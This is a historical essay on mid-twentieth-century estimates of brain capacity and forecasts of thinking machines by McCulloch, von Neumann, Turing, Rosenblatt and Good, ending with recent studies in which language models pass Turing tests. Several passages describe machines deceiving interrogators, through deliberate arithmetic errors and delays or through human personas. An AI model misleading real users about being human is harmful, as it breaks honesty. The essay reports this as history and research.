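Ten billion tubes at 5 watts each would draw 50 gigawatts. ENIAC used 150 kilowatts, about 7.5 watts per tube, and at that rate the total would be 75 gigawatts. Niagara Falls cannot supply nearly that much. The New York Power Authority's *Niagara Power Project* gives a maximum of 2.6 gigawatts for the American plants, and Ontario Power Generation gives about 2.1 gigawatts for its Canadian stations. Practical Engineering (2025) puts the region's total at around 5 gigawatts. Engineers built much of this capacity after McCulloch spoke.

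More turbines would not help much. According to the New York Power Authority, a little over 200,000 cubic feet of water a second flows into the river from Lake Erie. Lake Ontario lies about 100 metres lower, as NASA Earth Observatory (2001) notes. Even if every drop passed through a perfect turbine over the whole of that height, the power would be about 5.6 gigawatts:

5,660 m³/s × 1,000 kg/m³ × 9.8 m/s² × 100 m ≈ 5.6 × 10⁹ W.

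McCulloch's machine would therefore have needed at least nine times the power Niagara could supply. He was right about the building, since at von Neumann's packing density ten billion tubes would fill several million cubic metres, a few times the volume of the Empire State Building. Cooling the machine would have been easy, because fifty gigawatts would warm the whole river by only about 2 degrees Celsius.

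Ten billion transistors, at a tenth of a watt each, would draw 1 gigawatt, about a fifth of what the Niagara plants can now produce. They would occupy between 100,000 and a million cubic metres, the volume of one very large building. By the mid-1950s, transistors had made a machine with as many switches as the brain has neurons conceivable, though building one would have been wildly impractical.

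McCulloch had earlier made the Niagara comparison for a much smaller machine, in *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, presented at the 1948 symposium where von Neumann gave his lecture. He wrote that ten million tubes could match the brain because tubes were a thousand times faster than neurons, but that they too would need the falls and the river. This time he overstated the difficulty. Ten million tubes draw 50 to 100 megawatts, and the first large power station at Niagara already produced about 40 megawatts in 1895, according to Practical Engineering. His estimate also assumes that faster components can freely make up for having fewer of them, which von Neumann warned against.

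McCulloch's figure for the brain's own power is also wrong. He told the engineers that the brain warms the pint of blood passing through it each minute by one degree Fahrenheit. He correctly calculated that this takes about a quarter of a kilogram calorie a minute, but then converted it to "only 2.4 watts". A kilogram calorie is 4,184 joules, so the answer should be 0.25 × 4,184 ÷ 60, or about 17 watts. His 1955 figure of 25 watts was much closer. The error is about a factor of seven, which hardly affects a comparison where the difference is a factor of a hundred million.

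Neurons were also cheaper than tubes. McCulloch said that if a human being cost a million dollars to produce, a nerve cell would cost less than a mill, which is a tenth of a cent. Dividing a million dollars by ten billion neurons actually gives a hundredth of a cent each. Ten billion simple tubes would have cost $5 billion to $10 billion at Berkeley's price, excluding the wiring.

### How remote a machine brain looked

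Around 1950, these figures gave little reason to hope for a machine on the scale of the brain. The largest computers had about ten thousand switches. The brain had a million times as many neurons, so matching it would take twenty doublings. In 1948 von Neumann expected the next machines to be smaller, with only 2,000 to 6,000 tubes, because designers had found better ways to build memory than with switches. He thought later machines might be larger again, but probably not beyond a few tens of thousands of switches while engineers kept to the same techniques.

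He attributed part of the difference in size to materials. A tube works with tens of volts across a gap of about a millimetre, and a neuron with tens of millivolts across its membrane, so by his estimate the electric field is about equally strong in both. The tube is bigger because its gap is bigger. Engineers could not safely shrink the gap because two pieces of metal separated only by a vacuum may touch when shaken, and may weld together if their voltages differ. A nerve membrane, by contrast, usually repairs itself after an injury.

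Larger machines also had to be more reliable. A long computation might take 10¹² operations, and a single error could ruin it. Telephone engineers considered a relay excellent if it failed once in a billion operations. Von Neumann later showed that a designer can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by sending each signal along a bundle of lines and taking the value that most of them carry. In Shannon's example, each part fails once in 200 operations, and 60,000 such parts do the work of one almost perfect part. A machine of the brain's complexity and speed could then run for a hundred years with about one error.

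Shannon thought that the brain might owe its reliability to redundancy of this kind. If it needed that much redundancy, ten billion neurons would do the work of fewer than 200,000 perfect switches, and the usual target would be far too high. McCulloch had a milder version of the idea, in which nervous systems run a computation along many parallel paths and act only when the signals agree. He thought this was impractical for machines. Nobody could say how much of the brain was spare capacity in this sense, so the number of neurons was an uncertain target even if each one was a switch.

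Neither man used his comparison to predict a date, although von Neumann's two sets of figures give a poor estimate of the rate of improvement. The machine's disadvantage fell from a factor of a million in 1948 to ten thousand in about 1955. If it had kept falling a hundredfold every seven or eight years, electronic parts would have matched neurons in efficiency by about 1970. But much of the fall came from the change in how von Neumann calculated the figures, and even with equally efficient parts, someone would still have had to build the machine and work out how to organise it.

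### Chips with more transistors than the brain has neurons

Transistors on a single processor can now outnumber the brain's neurons, even by the modern count of about 86 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an AI processor released in 2025, has 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon, each of which has more transistors than the brain has neurons. The processor uses up to 1,400 watts, whereas McCulloch's tubes would have needed tens of gigawatts.

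The Niagara argument therefore fails. In 1949 a brain-sized machine looked absurd because of the size, power use and price of its parts, but those obstacles applied to tubes and not to later components. Von Neumann had already blamed the materials in 1948 and said that something else might soon replace the tube.

The parity shows little about intelligence. A 64-gigabyte memory card stores its data in more than a hundred billion transistors, even if each one holds four binary digits, and it cannot think. Counting neurons has a similar weakness, because about four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to coordinate movement. The cortex, which matters more for reasoning and language, has only about 16 billion. If that number is the right target, engineers reached it earlier. If the right unit is the synapse, as von Neumann suspected, the target is at least 86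 trillion, at a thousand synapses per neuron, and the Nvidia chip has only about one four-hundredth as many transistors.

By von Neumann's own measure, which includes speed, the machine is now ahead of the brain by a factor of about a million for each watt. A transistor in the Nvidia chip uses about 7 × 10⁻⁹ watts. A neuron uses 2 or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts if the brain runs on 17 to 25 watts, so the brain still leads on power by a factor of 20 to 35. But the chip runs at about two billion cycles a second, which makes its transistors some thirty million times faster than a neuron that needs 15 milliseconds to recover.

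The chip's millionfold lead per watt counts one action of a transistor as equal to one action of a neuron, so it doesn't show that the chip does a million times as much thinking per watt. If a neuron's action is instead worth the 64,000 switch operations of a simple artificial neuron with a thousand inputs, the chip's lead shrinks to a factor of about 16. With ten thousand inputs, the factor is less than 2. A single switch operation usually takes several transistors, and many of the chip's transistors only store data or are idle during a given cycle, so the brain may well be ahead.

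## Turing's estimate of the brain's memory and his date of 2000

The best-known early forecast of a thinking machine measured the task by memory rather than by the number of neurons. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game whose results anyone could count. He then predicted when a machine would play the game, how much storage it would have and how often it would succeed.

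### The imitation game

The game begins with an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to decide which of them is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether interrogators would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper the machine's opponent is a man, and most people now understand the game as a machine and a human each trying to convince the interrogator that they are the human. Because the players only type, the machine's body and voice don't matter.

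The machine is allowed to deceive the interrogator. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, 105,621, comes after thirty seconds and is a hundred too low. In an introduction to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the philosopher Jack Copeland notes that a computer could use delays and mistakes in much the same way, since quick and faultless arithmetic would give it away.

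Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, to play the imitation game well. The computer he was using at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 binary digits. He predicted that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

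*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70 per cent belongs only to Turing's prediction, though many readers have taken it as the pass mark of the test. An interrogator who guesses is right half the time, so Turing was predicting a machine that people could still detect more often than not. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) states the same forecast as a wrong answer in at least 30% of sessions. Whether 30% would be a pass depends on how often men succeed in posing as women, and Turing gave no figure for that. The machine he predicted also falls well short of one that can do an ordinary adult's intellectual work. He hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but gave no date.

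The limit on storage makes the forecast more demanding because it rules out a machine that looks up every reply in a table of all possible conversations. Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy objected in 1956 that such a machine could pass Turing's test without thinking. If the interrogator types 500 characters in five minutes, using 30 different symbols, there are 30⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁷³⁹, and no machine with 10⁹ binary digits could hold a reply to each. Copeland similarly answers that such a table is possible in principle but not in the actual world, and that Turing needed his test to work only in the actual world.

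### From the brain's storage to a billion digits

Turing wrote that estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, but he did not say who had made them or how. He leaned towards the lower values, and thought that the brain used only a very small fraction of its storage for the higher kinds of thinking and most of the rest for keeping visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits to play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man". He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹, twice as much.

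Turing's figure of 10⁹ bits rests on two guesses, one about the brain's capacity and one about the share of it used for thinking, which nobody had measured. The figure is a tenth of the lowest estimate of the brain's capacity and a millionth of the highest. The forecast could still be right if the figure were fairly far off, because Turing did not expect storage to be the difficult part. He considered 10⁷ bits quite practicable with the techniques of 1950. Reaching 10⁹ bits from the Manchester machine required an increase of about 6,000 times, or between twelve and thirteen doublings, which meant doubling storage every four years for half a century.

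Turing was even less worried about speed, and thought computers would probably not have to become any faster. The parts of a computer that "can be regarded as analogs of nerve cells" already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he treated this as a margin of safety that could absorb losses of speed from many causes.

Turing's reasoning relies most on the switch analogy here, and this step is weak. The brain had about a million neurons for every switch in the largest computers, so a computer with a thousandfold advantage in speed would still fall short by a factor of a thousand if all the neurons are at work. The speed advantage would be enough only if thinking uses a small part of the brain, as Turing supposed for memory, or if a program can do the same work in far fewer steps. If one neuron does the work of many switches, the computer would fall even further short.

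The rest of Turing's argument hardly depends on what a neuron is. He stated that the nervous system is not a machine that moves between separate states, because a small difference in an incoming pulse can make a large difference to the outgoing one, but he argued that an interrogator could not exploit this. His example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact answers. If asked for the value of π, a digital computer could imitate the analyser by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely. Although the computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer, it could give the right sort of answer, which is all the game requires. Turing also considered it a very superficial similarity that brains and computers both use electricity, since Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design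 for a computer was entirely mechanical.

### Sixty programmers for fifty years

With storage and speed out of the way, Turing concluded that the problem was mainly one of programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he worked out what it would take to fill the machine's store at that rate:

60 workers × 1,000 digits a day × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits.

With 300 working days a year, the total is 0.9 × 10⁹, so sixty people could just about do the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

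Turing took the fifty years as given and calculated how many workers would be needed. The sum cannot be the source of the date, because on the same assumptions three hundred people would finish in ten years. He did not derive the date anywhere else in the paper. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views, and that only waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment would really support them. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, later described the paper as propaganda more than philosophy, meant to persuade people to take intelligent machines seriously. Turing labelled his prediction a conjecture, and said that conjectures do no harm as long as the writer labels them as such.

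The calculation was useful mainly as an argument against writing the program by hand. Sixty people would have to work for fifty years without a mistake, and they would have to know in advance everything the machine should do. Turing wanted a faster method, and he based it on how a newborn's mind develops into an adult's through education and other experience. A programmer might write only the child's mind and then teach it. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, people would have to write only a small part of the 10⁹ digits, and teaching would supply the rest.

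Turing did not expect anyone to get the child program right at the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's design corresponding to heredity and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it, instead of waiting for a helpful mutation to occur by chance.

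The teaching could rely partly on reward and punishment signals, which would make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. Turing saw that this is a very slow way to convey information, because the number of signals limits how much the pupil can learn. At one binary digit per signal, filling a store of 10⁹ digits would take a signal every 1.6 seconds, day and night, for fifty years. The teacher would therefore also need a language for giving the machine orders and facts. Turing had tried teaching one simple child machine, but he thought his method too unorthodox to count the experiment as a real success.

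Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take as much work as educating a child. He did not estimate how long it would take to find a child program worth educating, which was the main unknown in his forecast.

### Von Neumann's estimate of lifetime memory

In the lectures he prepared in 1956, von Neumann arrived at a figure for the brain's memory that makes Turing's look tiny. He began with a sensory cell, which seemed to take in about 14 distinct impressions a second, and counted each impression as one binary digit. He then supposed that all ten billion nerve cells take in information at this rate, from outside the body or from within it. Finally, he supposed that the brain never truly forgets anything, for which he thought there was some evidence. Over a lifetime of sixty years, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds, this gives

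14 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10²⁰ binary digits.

Von Neumann's estimate is more than ten orders of magnitude above the low end of Turing's range, and more than five above the top. They differ because von Neumann calculated how much information would reach the brain if every cell were a receptor, and assumed that the brain keeps all of it, whereas Turing wanted to know how much a machine would need in order to hold a conversation. A brain that filled a capacity of 10¹⁰ binary digits evenly over sixty years would keep about 5 a second. Von Neumann's would keep 140 billion a second, enough to fill the whole store of Turing's machine in seven thousandths of a second.

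Nobody could say which estimate was nearer the truth, because nobody knew how the brain stores memories. Von Neumann wrote that people were as ignorant of where memory resides as the Greeks who placed the mind in the diaphragm. He suggested that use might lower a cell's threshold or change its connections, that loops of cells might keep one another active, or that memory might be chemical, perhaps even connected with the genes. Each mechanism would allow a different capacity. Von Neumann's total comes to 28 billion binary digits per neuron, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a neuron is only a switch.

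His assumptions inflate the figure. Most neurons receive their input from other neurons, so counting them all as receptors counts much of the same information repeatedly, and people seem to forget most of what they see. He called the figure a rough orienting estimate, but his defence of it is hard to accept. He thought the brain's lead over computers in memory was not unreasonably larger than its lead in number of components. Computers of the time could store 10⁵ to 10⁶ binary digits, so by his own figures the brain had at least 10¹⁴ times as much memory but only about a million times as many components.

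A forecast based on memory therefore depended heavily on which estimate of the brain's capacity the forecaster chose. If storage had doubled every four years, as Turing's forecast required, it would have reached 10⁹ in 2000 and von Neumann's figure in about 2150, though von Neumann gave no date.

### A hundred years, in 1952

In *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a BBC radio discussion from January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson questioned Turing about his test. When Newman raised the case of a machine that must stand a chance in the test with "no questions barred", Turing said that this would take "at least 100 years", which means 2052 or later. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who studied the scripts, quotes the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

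Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. She is right that his 1950 forecast was not about passing. He predicted that after five minutes of questioning, an interrogator would make the right identification no more than 70 per cent of the time. A machine might manage that decades before it could survive a long and searching examination, so the two dates are compatible.

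He may also have become more cautious. The 1950 game did not bar any questions either, and a machine that fools three interrogators in ten surely stands some chance. Another remark from the broadcast, quoted in Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper, also suggests more caution. Newman said that the Manchester computer could find the best move in chess by analysing every possible game, but that this would take thousands of millions of years. Turing replied that "this time factor" was the one question that would involve all the real technical difficulty, whereas in 1950 he had said that computers were probably fast enough already.

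### The result in 2000

*Variations of the Turing Test* (2009) notes that personal computers with 10⁹ binary digits of main memory became common around the turn of the millennium, and calls this part of Turing's prediction impressively accurate. Larger and more expensive machines had that much memory earlier, so the rest of the forecast did not fail for lack of storage.

Turing's prediction about conversation had not come true by 2000. As of 2009, nobody had won the Loebner Prize, a contest that offered a reward for a program that could pass as human. The best result came from a program called Elbot, which convinced 3 of 12 interrogators (25%) several years after Turing's date, one interrogator short of his figure. IEEE Spectrum rejects the later publicity for Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy to excuse its mistakes. The disguise was within the rules, since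 Turing had said in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks", but it shows how a program can get through a short conversation by lowering the interrogator's expectations.

### Language models in the imitation game

In 2025, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released the first clear evidence that a large language model could pass the Turing test. They published it with a further experiment in 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Dolan (2026) describes the design of the study in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. One group of participants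 was 126 students at the University of California San Diego, and another was 158 people recruited online. The researchers told some models only that they were taking part in a Turing test, and gave others a "persona", an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and slang.

Another 205 people later took part in fifteen-minute conversations. The last column of the table corresponds to the chance of a correct identification, which Turing put at no more than 70 per cent.

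| Program | Minutes | Interrogators who took it for the human | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 5 | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 | 59% | 41% |
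| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | 15 | 17% | 83% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person nearly three times out of four, far more often than Turing had forecast. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met his forecast even without a persona, although interrogators then identified them correctly more often than not. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, fell only seven percentage points short, so the threshold was evidently rather low and a program could come close to it without much intelligence.

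The experiments leave little doubt that machines can now do what Turing predicted, about 25 years after his date. Whether they pass his full test is more contentious. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) followed his instructions more closely, including the comparison game in which a man imitates a woman, and set no short time limit. Only one participant mistook the language model for the human. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin and colleagues suggested that short limits had produced the earlier successes. But they tested GPT-4, an older model, and Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute experiment indicates that more time alone is not enough to identify newer models, at least when ordinary people ask the questions. GPT-4 had also done worse in an earlier study by Jones and Bergen. According to *Who are you?*, interrogators in that study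 judged it human in 49.7% of games and real people human in 66%.

The result does not seem to depend on the test being in English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 passed a Finnish version in which the judge chose between a person and the model after every question. Only 36 people completed it, but most of those who had signed up used language models at least once a month, so they had some familiarity with how such programs write.

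Turing's other prediction, about educated opinion, has fared less well, since anyone who says in 2026 that machines think can still expect to be contradicted. Jones and Bergen warn that passing the test does not show that a machine has genuine intelligence. According to Dolan, their interrogators mostly made small talk and tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human being. Bergen said he thought Turing had mathematical and logical ability in mind instead.

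The successful programs also needed far more than Turing allowed them. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits. That is 6,500 times his limit, though well within his range for the whole brain. A much smaller program might be able to play the game, since LLaMa can do many other things, but these experiments do not show that one can. Turing's claim about speed fails by a wider margin. The model has to multiply and add with nearly all of its numbers to produce each word or part of a word. At ENIAC's 5,000 additions a second, the additions alone would take about two and a half years per word.

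Turing was right that people would not write the program by hand. The makers of language models write a fairly short learning program that fills the memory from examples, and much of the resulting model is obscure to them, as Turing expected a learning machine's inner workings to be to its teacher. But he imagined that the machine would need about as much teaching as a child, whereas these models learn from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

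## Forecasts that relied on imitating nerve networks

Turing hoped that someone would find a child machine that was worth teaching. Frank Rosenblatt, who worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, set out to build one from imitation neurons, and in 1957 he published his first design for a perceptron. I. J. Good took up the idea and forecast dates for it. Rosenblatt and Good both expected a large enough network of simple cells to become intelligent through experience, so their forecasts relied on imitating the brain far more than Turing's did.

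### How a perceptron learns

Rosenblatt (1958) described the perceptron in his laboratory's magazine. Its sensory units form a grid, like a coarse retina, and each is either on or off. Each association unit receives signals from several sensory units picked at random. Some of these connections stimulate and others inhibit, and the unit becomes active if the stimulation outweighs the inhibition by enough. The response units give the machine's answer.

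The simplest perceptron has one response unit, which answers 1 or 0. Half of the association units push it towards 1 and the other half towards 0, and the half with the stronger total signal determines the answer. Each association unit has a "value", the strength of the signal it sends when active. After each answer, the response unit sends a signal back to the half that produced it, and the active units in that half gain value. Rosenblatt called this reinforcement. An experimenter can train the machine by forcing it to give the right answer.

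Suppose each half has five units, all with a value of 1. A square activates units 1, 2 and 3 in both halves, and a circle activates units 3, 4 and 5. The experimenter shows the square and forces the answer 1, which raises units 1, 2 and 3 in the first half to a value of 2. The experimenter then shows the circle and forces the answer 0, which does the same for units 3, 4 and 5 in the second half. The machine now responds as follows:

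| Picture | Active units | Total for 1 | Total for 0 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same square | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| the same circle | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| a new square | 1, 2, 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The machine classifies the new square correctly because that square activates two of the units that the old one strengthened. After so little training, the machine could easily have been wrong. Rosenblatt wanted 100 to 200 examples of each shape, in various positions. For a perceptron with 100 association units in each half, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, he predicted 92% correct answers on shapes it had been trained on and 85% on new ones, compared with 50% from guessing.

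Good explained that this might work because, after enough practice, any new square covers much the same area as some square the machine has already been shown. A perceptron that sorts squares from circles this way compares patches of light and does not use the fact that a square has four equal sides.

Rosenblatt wrote that the perceptron did not conflict with anything known about the nervous system. Only the value of the association units had no clear counterpart in the brain, which he attributed to the difficulty of measuring it. But the perceptron learns by changing these values, so its likeness to the brain was weakest in the part that mattered most for a forecast.

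### The 1958 demonstration and the headlines

The US Navy, which was paying for the research, presented the perceptron to reporters in July 1958. Nobody had built one yet, so a program on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM 704 computer imitated it. According to the New York Times, after fifty attempts the program could tell cards with a square on the left half from cards with a square on the right. The point of the demonstration was that it had learned to do this without anyone programming in the rule. The task was very easy, since two light meters, one for each half of the card, could do it.

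The same newspaper reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. It also reported that later perceptrons were expected to recognise people and call out their names. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes the headline of a second New York Times article, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", and applies it to the Mark I Perceptron, a room-sized machine with 400 light sensors. But the Mark I was still unfinished that summer, when Rosenblatt wrote that he expected a working model within a year.

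Rosenblatt later blamed the press. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961), he compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and quoted an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He insisted that the perceptron was a model of the brain and that inventing devices for artificial intelligence was not his main concern. He had already been saying similar things in public. In reply to a question in 1960, he said he wanted to duplicate human learning, or at least understand it. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) reprint the reply in *perceptron*, a book of poems and documents about him.

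Rosenblatt's complaint is only partly fair, because he wrote with nearly as much excitement as the newspapers in his own 1958 article. He announced that a machine able to perceive and identify its surroundings without human training would soon exist, and the subtitle described it as responding "like the human mind". He thought that perceptrons could in principle read handwriting and obey spoken commands. He imagined later ones translating speech, summarising library documents, landing aircraft and describing unknown environments in space. He was more careful about timing. He expected no practical uses in the immediate future, said that the next stage might take two years or ten, and gave no date for a machine with human abilities.

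The claim about learning without training depended on a theorem. Rosenblatt had found that a perceptron without training eventually gives the same answer to every input. He therefore let the values fade over time, and reported a proof that such a machine would sort its inputs into meaningful classes. In his December 1958 lecture, however, Good said that Rosenblatt had apparently withdrawn all his theorems. Good had heard this from people who had heard Rosenblatt speak at a symposium the month before.

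The experiments were also hard to assess. Rosenblatt had written that simulations on the IBM 704 confirmed all his main predictions, but Good could find no proper report of them. As far as Good could tell, a perceptron could distinguish left from right, and "there was a rumour" that it could distinguish squares from circles. He listed the choice of a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions, along with publicity that had helped bring in a $100,000 grant.

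### Good's guess of twenty years

Good made his own first forecast in the same lecture. Of the fifteen features of the cortex on his list, he argued most fully for copying two, the partly random wiring and the parallel activity.

Good reasoned that because even identical twins have different fingerprints, chance must also determine much of the fine wiring of the cortex, which is far more complicated. A machine could also start with random wiring. A large enough random network would contain every smaller network the machine might need, while a planned network might leave out something important. Good admitted that randomness solves some design problems by evading them.

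Good based his argument for parallel activity on a filing system for documents. Each subject has its own random pattern of holes, and a clerk punches the patterns for all of a document's subjects into one card. The system works best when about half of a card's possible holes are punched. By analogy, Good argued, a brain makes the best use of its neurons if a fair share of them are active at any time and each takes part in many different combinations. He expected the eventual machine to combine such a network with an ordinary computer, which would handle the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed.

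Good then guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1988, with 1978 as the central date. The range applied only if someone built such a brain within the next hundred years, which he considered more likely than not.

The main argument against an early date was the huge number of neurons in the human cortex. But Good thought that within ten years electronic parts might be small, cheap, more reliable than neurons and a million times faster. Engineers could also select designs intelligently, whereas evolution had been wasteful and blind. Programs on ordinary computers had already had some success. These are reasons to think the project possible, and perhaps quicker than evolution, but none of them gives a number of years. Good said that his figure of twenty years was a guess.

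He expected rapid change after that. A good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. He also suspected that no artificial brain would be of much use until it was close to this critical size, so people would have little time to adapt.

### From a lizard to Newton

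Good (1962) argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. After the lizard, a machine at the level of a baby would cost many times as much but require little that was new. Reaching the level of the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

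Good treated the time that evolution took as a measure of difficulty, but he used the wrong interval, because the million years cover only the human form. The ancestors of lizards and humans separated about 300 million years ago, so by his measure the step from lizard to baby is hundreds of times longer than he implied, though still short compared with the whole history of life. The measure is also doubtful, because evolution can take a long time to produce something that engineers find easy, and a short time to produce something they find hard. Good mentioned that a lizard cannot play draughts, which computers could already do when he wrote.

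He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, which is about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion, in 1962 dollars. Because 1978 is the middle of his earlier range, he seems to have repeated that guess rather than derived the year from the lizard argument.

The brain comparison did affect Good's cost estimate. He said the figure was so high because the cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites. At $500 million, each artificial neuron would cost five cents, including its dendrites. A single transistor had cost $20 eight years earlier. He added that he might have overestimated, because electronic parts would be about a million times faster than neurons. This assumes that a few fast parts can replace many slow ones, which von Neumann had warned against assuming.

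Good mentioned several ways he might be wrong. Machines might be useful only for retrieving information, translating languages and writing uninspired music and poetry. Very large brains, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise. A colleague, Robert Fairthorne, had warned him that he might learn little about large artificial networks from experiments on small ones. Good still thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no such limit.

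### Ultraintelligence within the century

Good's best-known forecast is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he drafted in 1963 and published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a much higher standard than matching an ordinary adult. He considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He thought the difference between the two standards hardly mattered, because engineers who could build a machine with ordinary human abilities could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

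Good now argued that a computer's speed would probably not make up for having fewer units than the brain. By about 1980 he expected large computers to run at a billion pulses a second, about a million times faster than the brain. A computer that does one thing at a time could do the work of a million neurons at most. The cortex has about five billion, so the computer would fall short by a factor of 5,000, even without counting the thousands of synapses on each cell. The machine would therefore have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once, and he assumed that it would contain a very large artificial neural network. He suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two neurons tuned closely to the same frequency would have a strong connection, and learning would consist of better tuning.

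He was not certain of this either, because he thought, as Shannon had, that much of the brain's activity might only make up for unreliable neurons.

At ten dollars per artificial neuron, Good put the cost of simulating a whole brain at $100 billion, 200 times his central estimate of 1962. He did not expect anyone to provide that much. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100 billion, and Good thought a project could get at most a thousandth of this, a "millikeynes". At the exchange rate of the time, that was $280 million, enough for 28 million artificial neurons, or about 0.3% of the number in the brain. By his figures, the first ultraintelligent machine could be built only if it needed a tiny fraction of the brain's number of neurons or if artificial neurons became several hundred times cheaper. He did not estimate how fast the price would fall.

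In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good proposed founding an association to deal with the dangers of such a machine. He also moved his predicted date for it to 1994, give or take ten years, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

| Year of forecast | Machine | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
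| 1958 (printed 1959) | a really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1988, centred on 1978 | about $100 million |
| 1962 | a machine at Newton's level that designs its successor | 1978 | $50 million to $5 billion |
| 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine | probably by 2000 | $100 billion to simulate every neuron |
| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004, centred on 1994 | |

In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, his central date moved 16 years later. Nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by 2004, the end of his latest range.

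### From copied cells to an intelligent machine

Good's and Rosenblatt's forecasts required large numbers of artificial neurons, but they depended mainly on the assumption that these neurons, once connected more or less at random, would organise themselves into something intelligent when a teacher rewarded and punished them. There was little evidence for this assumption.

The best argument for these forecasts was that a baby's network of cells learns to see, talk and reason, so some arrangement of cells must be able to. But a baby's brain is only partly random. Good himself listed the layers of the cortex, its seven or more types of neuron and the evolution behind it, and a machine that left these out might lack what makes the learning work. A resemblance between single artificial and real cells would not make up for that, and the resemblance was itself doubtful, because physiologists were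 discovering how complex single neurons are.

Good based his account of how the network might learn on the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that neurons that are often active together strengthen their connections and form an "assembly" that represents a thing or an idea. Good modified this theory and used it to argue that a network could learn the meanings of words by reinforcement, much as a child does, without its designers solving the problems of semantics. He claimed only that the theory gave this belief some "intuitive justification", and he called Hebb's original version speculative. The network would also need the right settings, which he expected researchers to find by trial and error.

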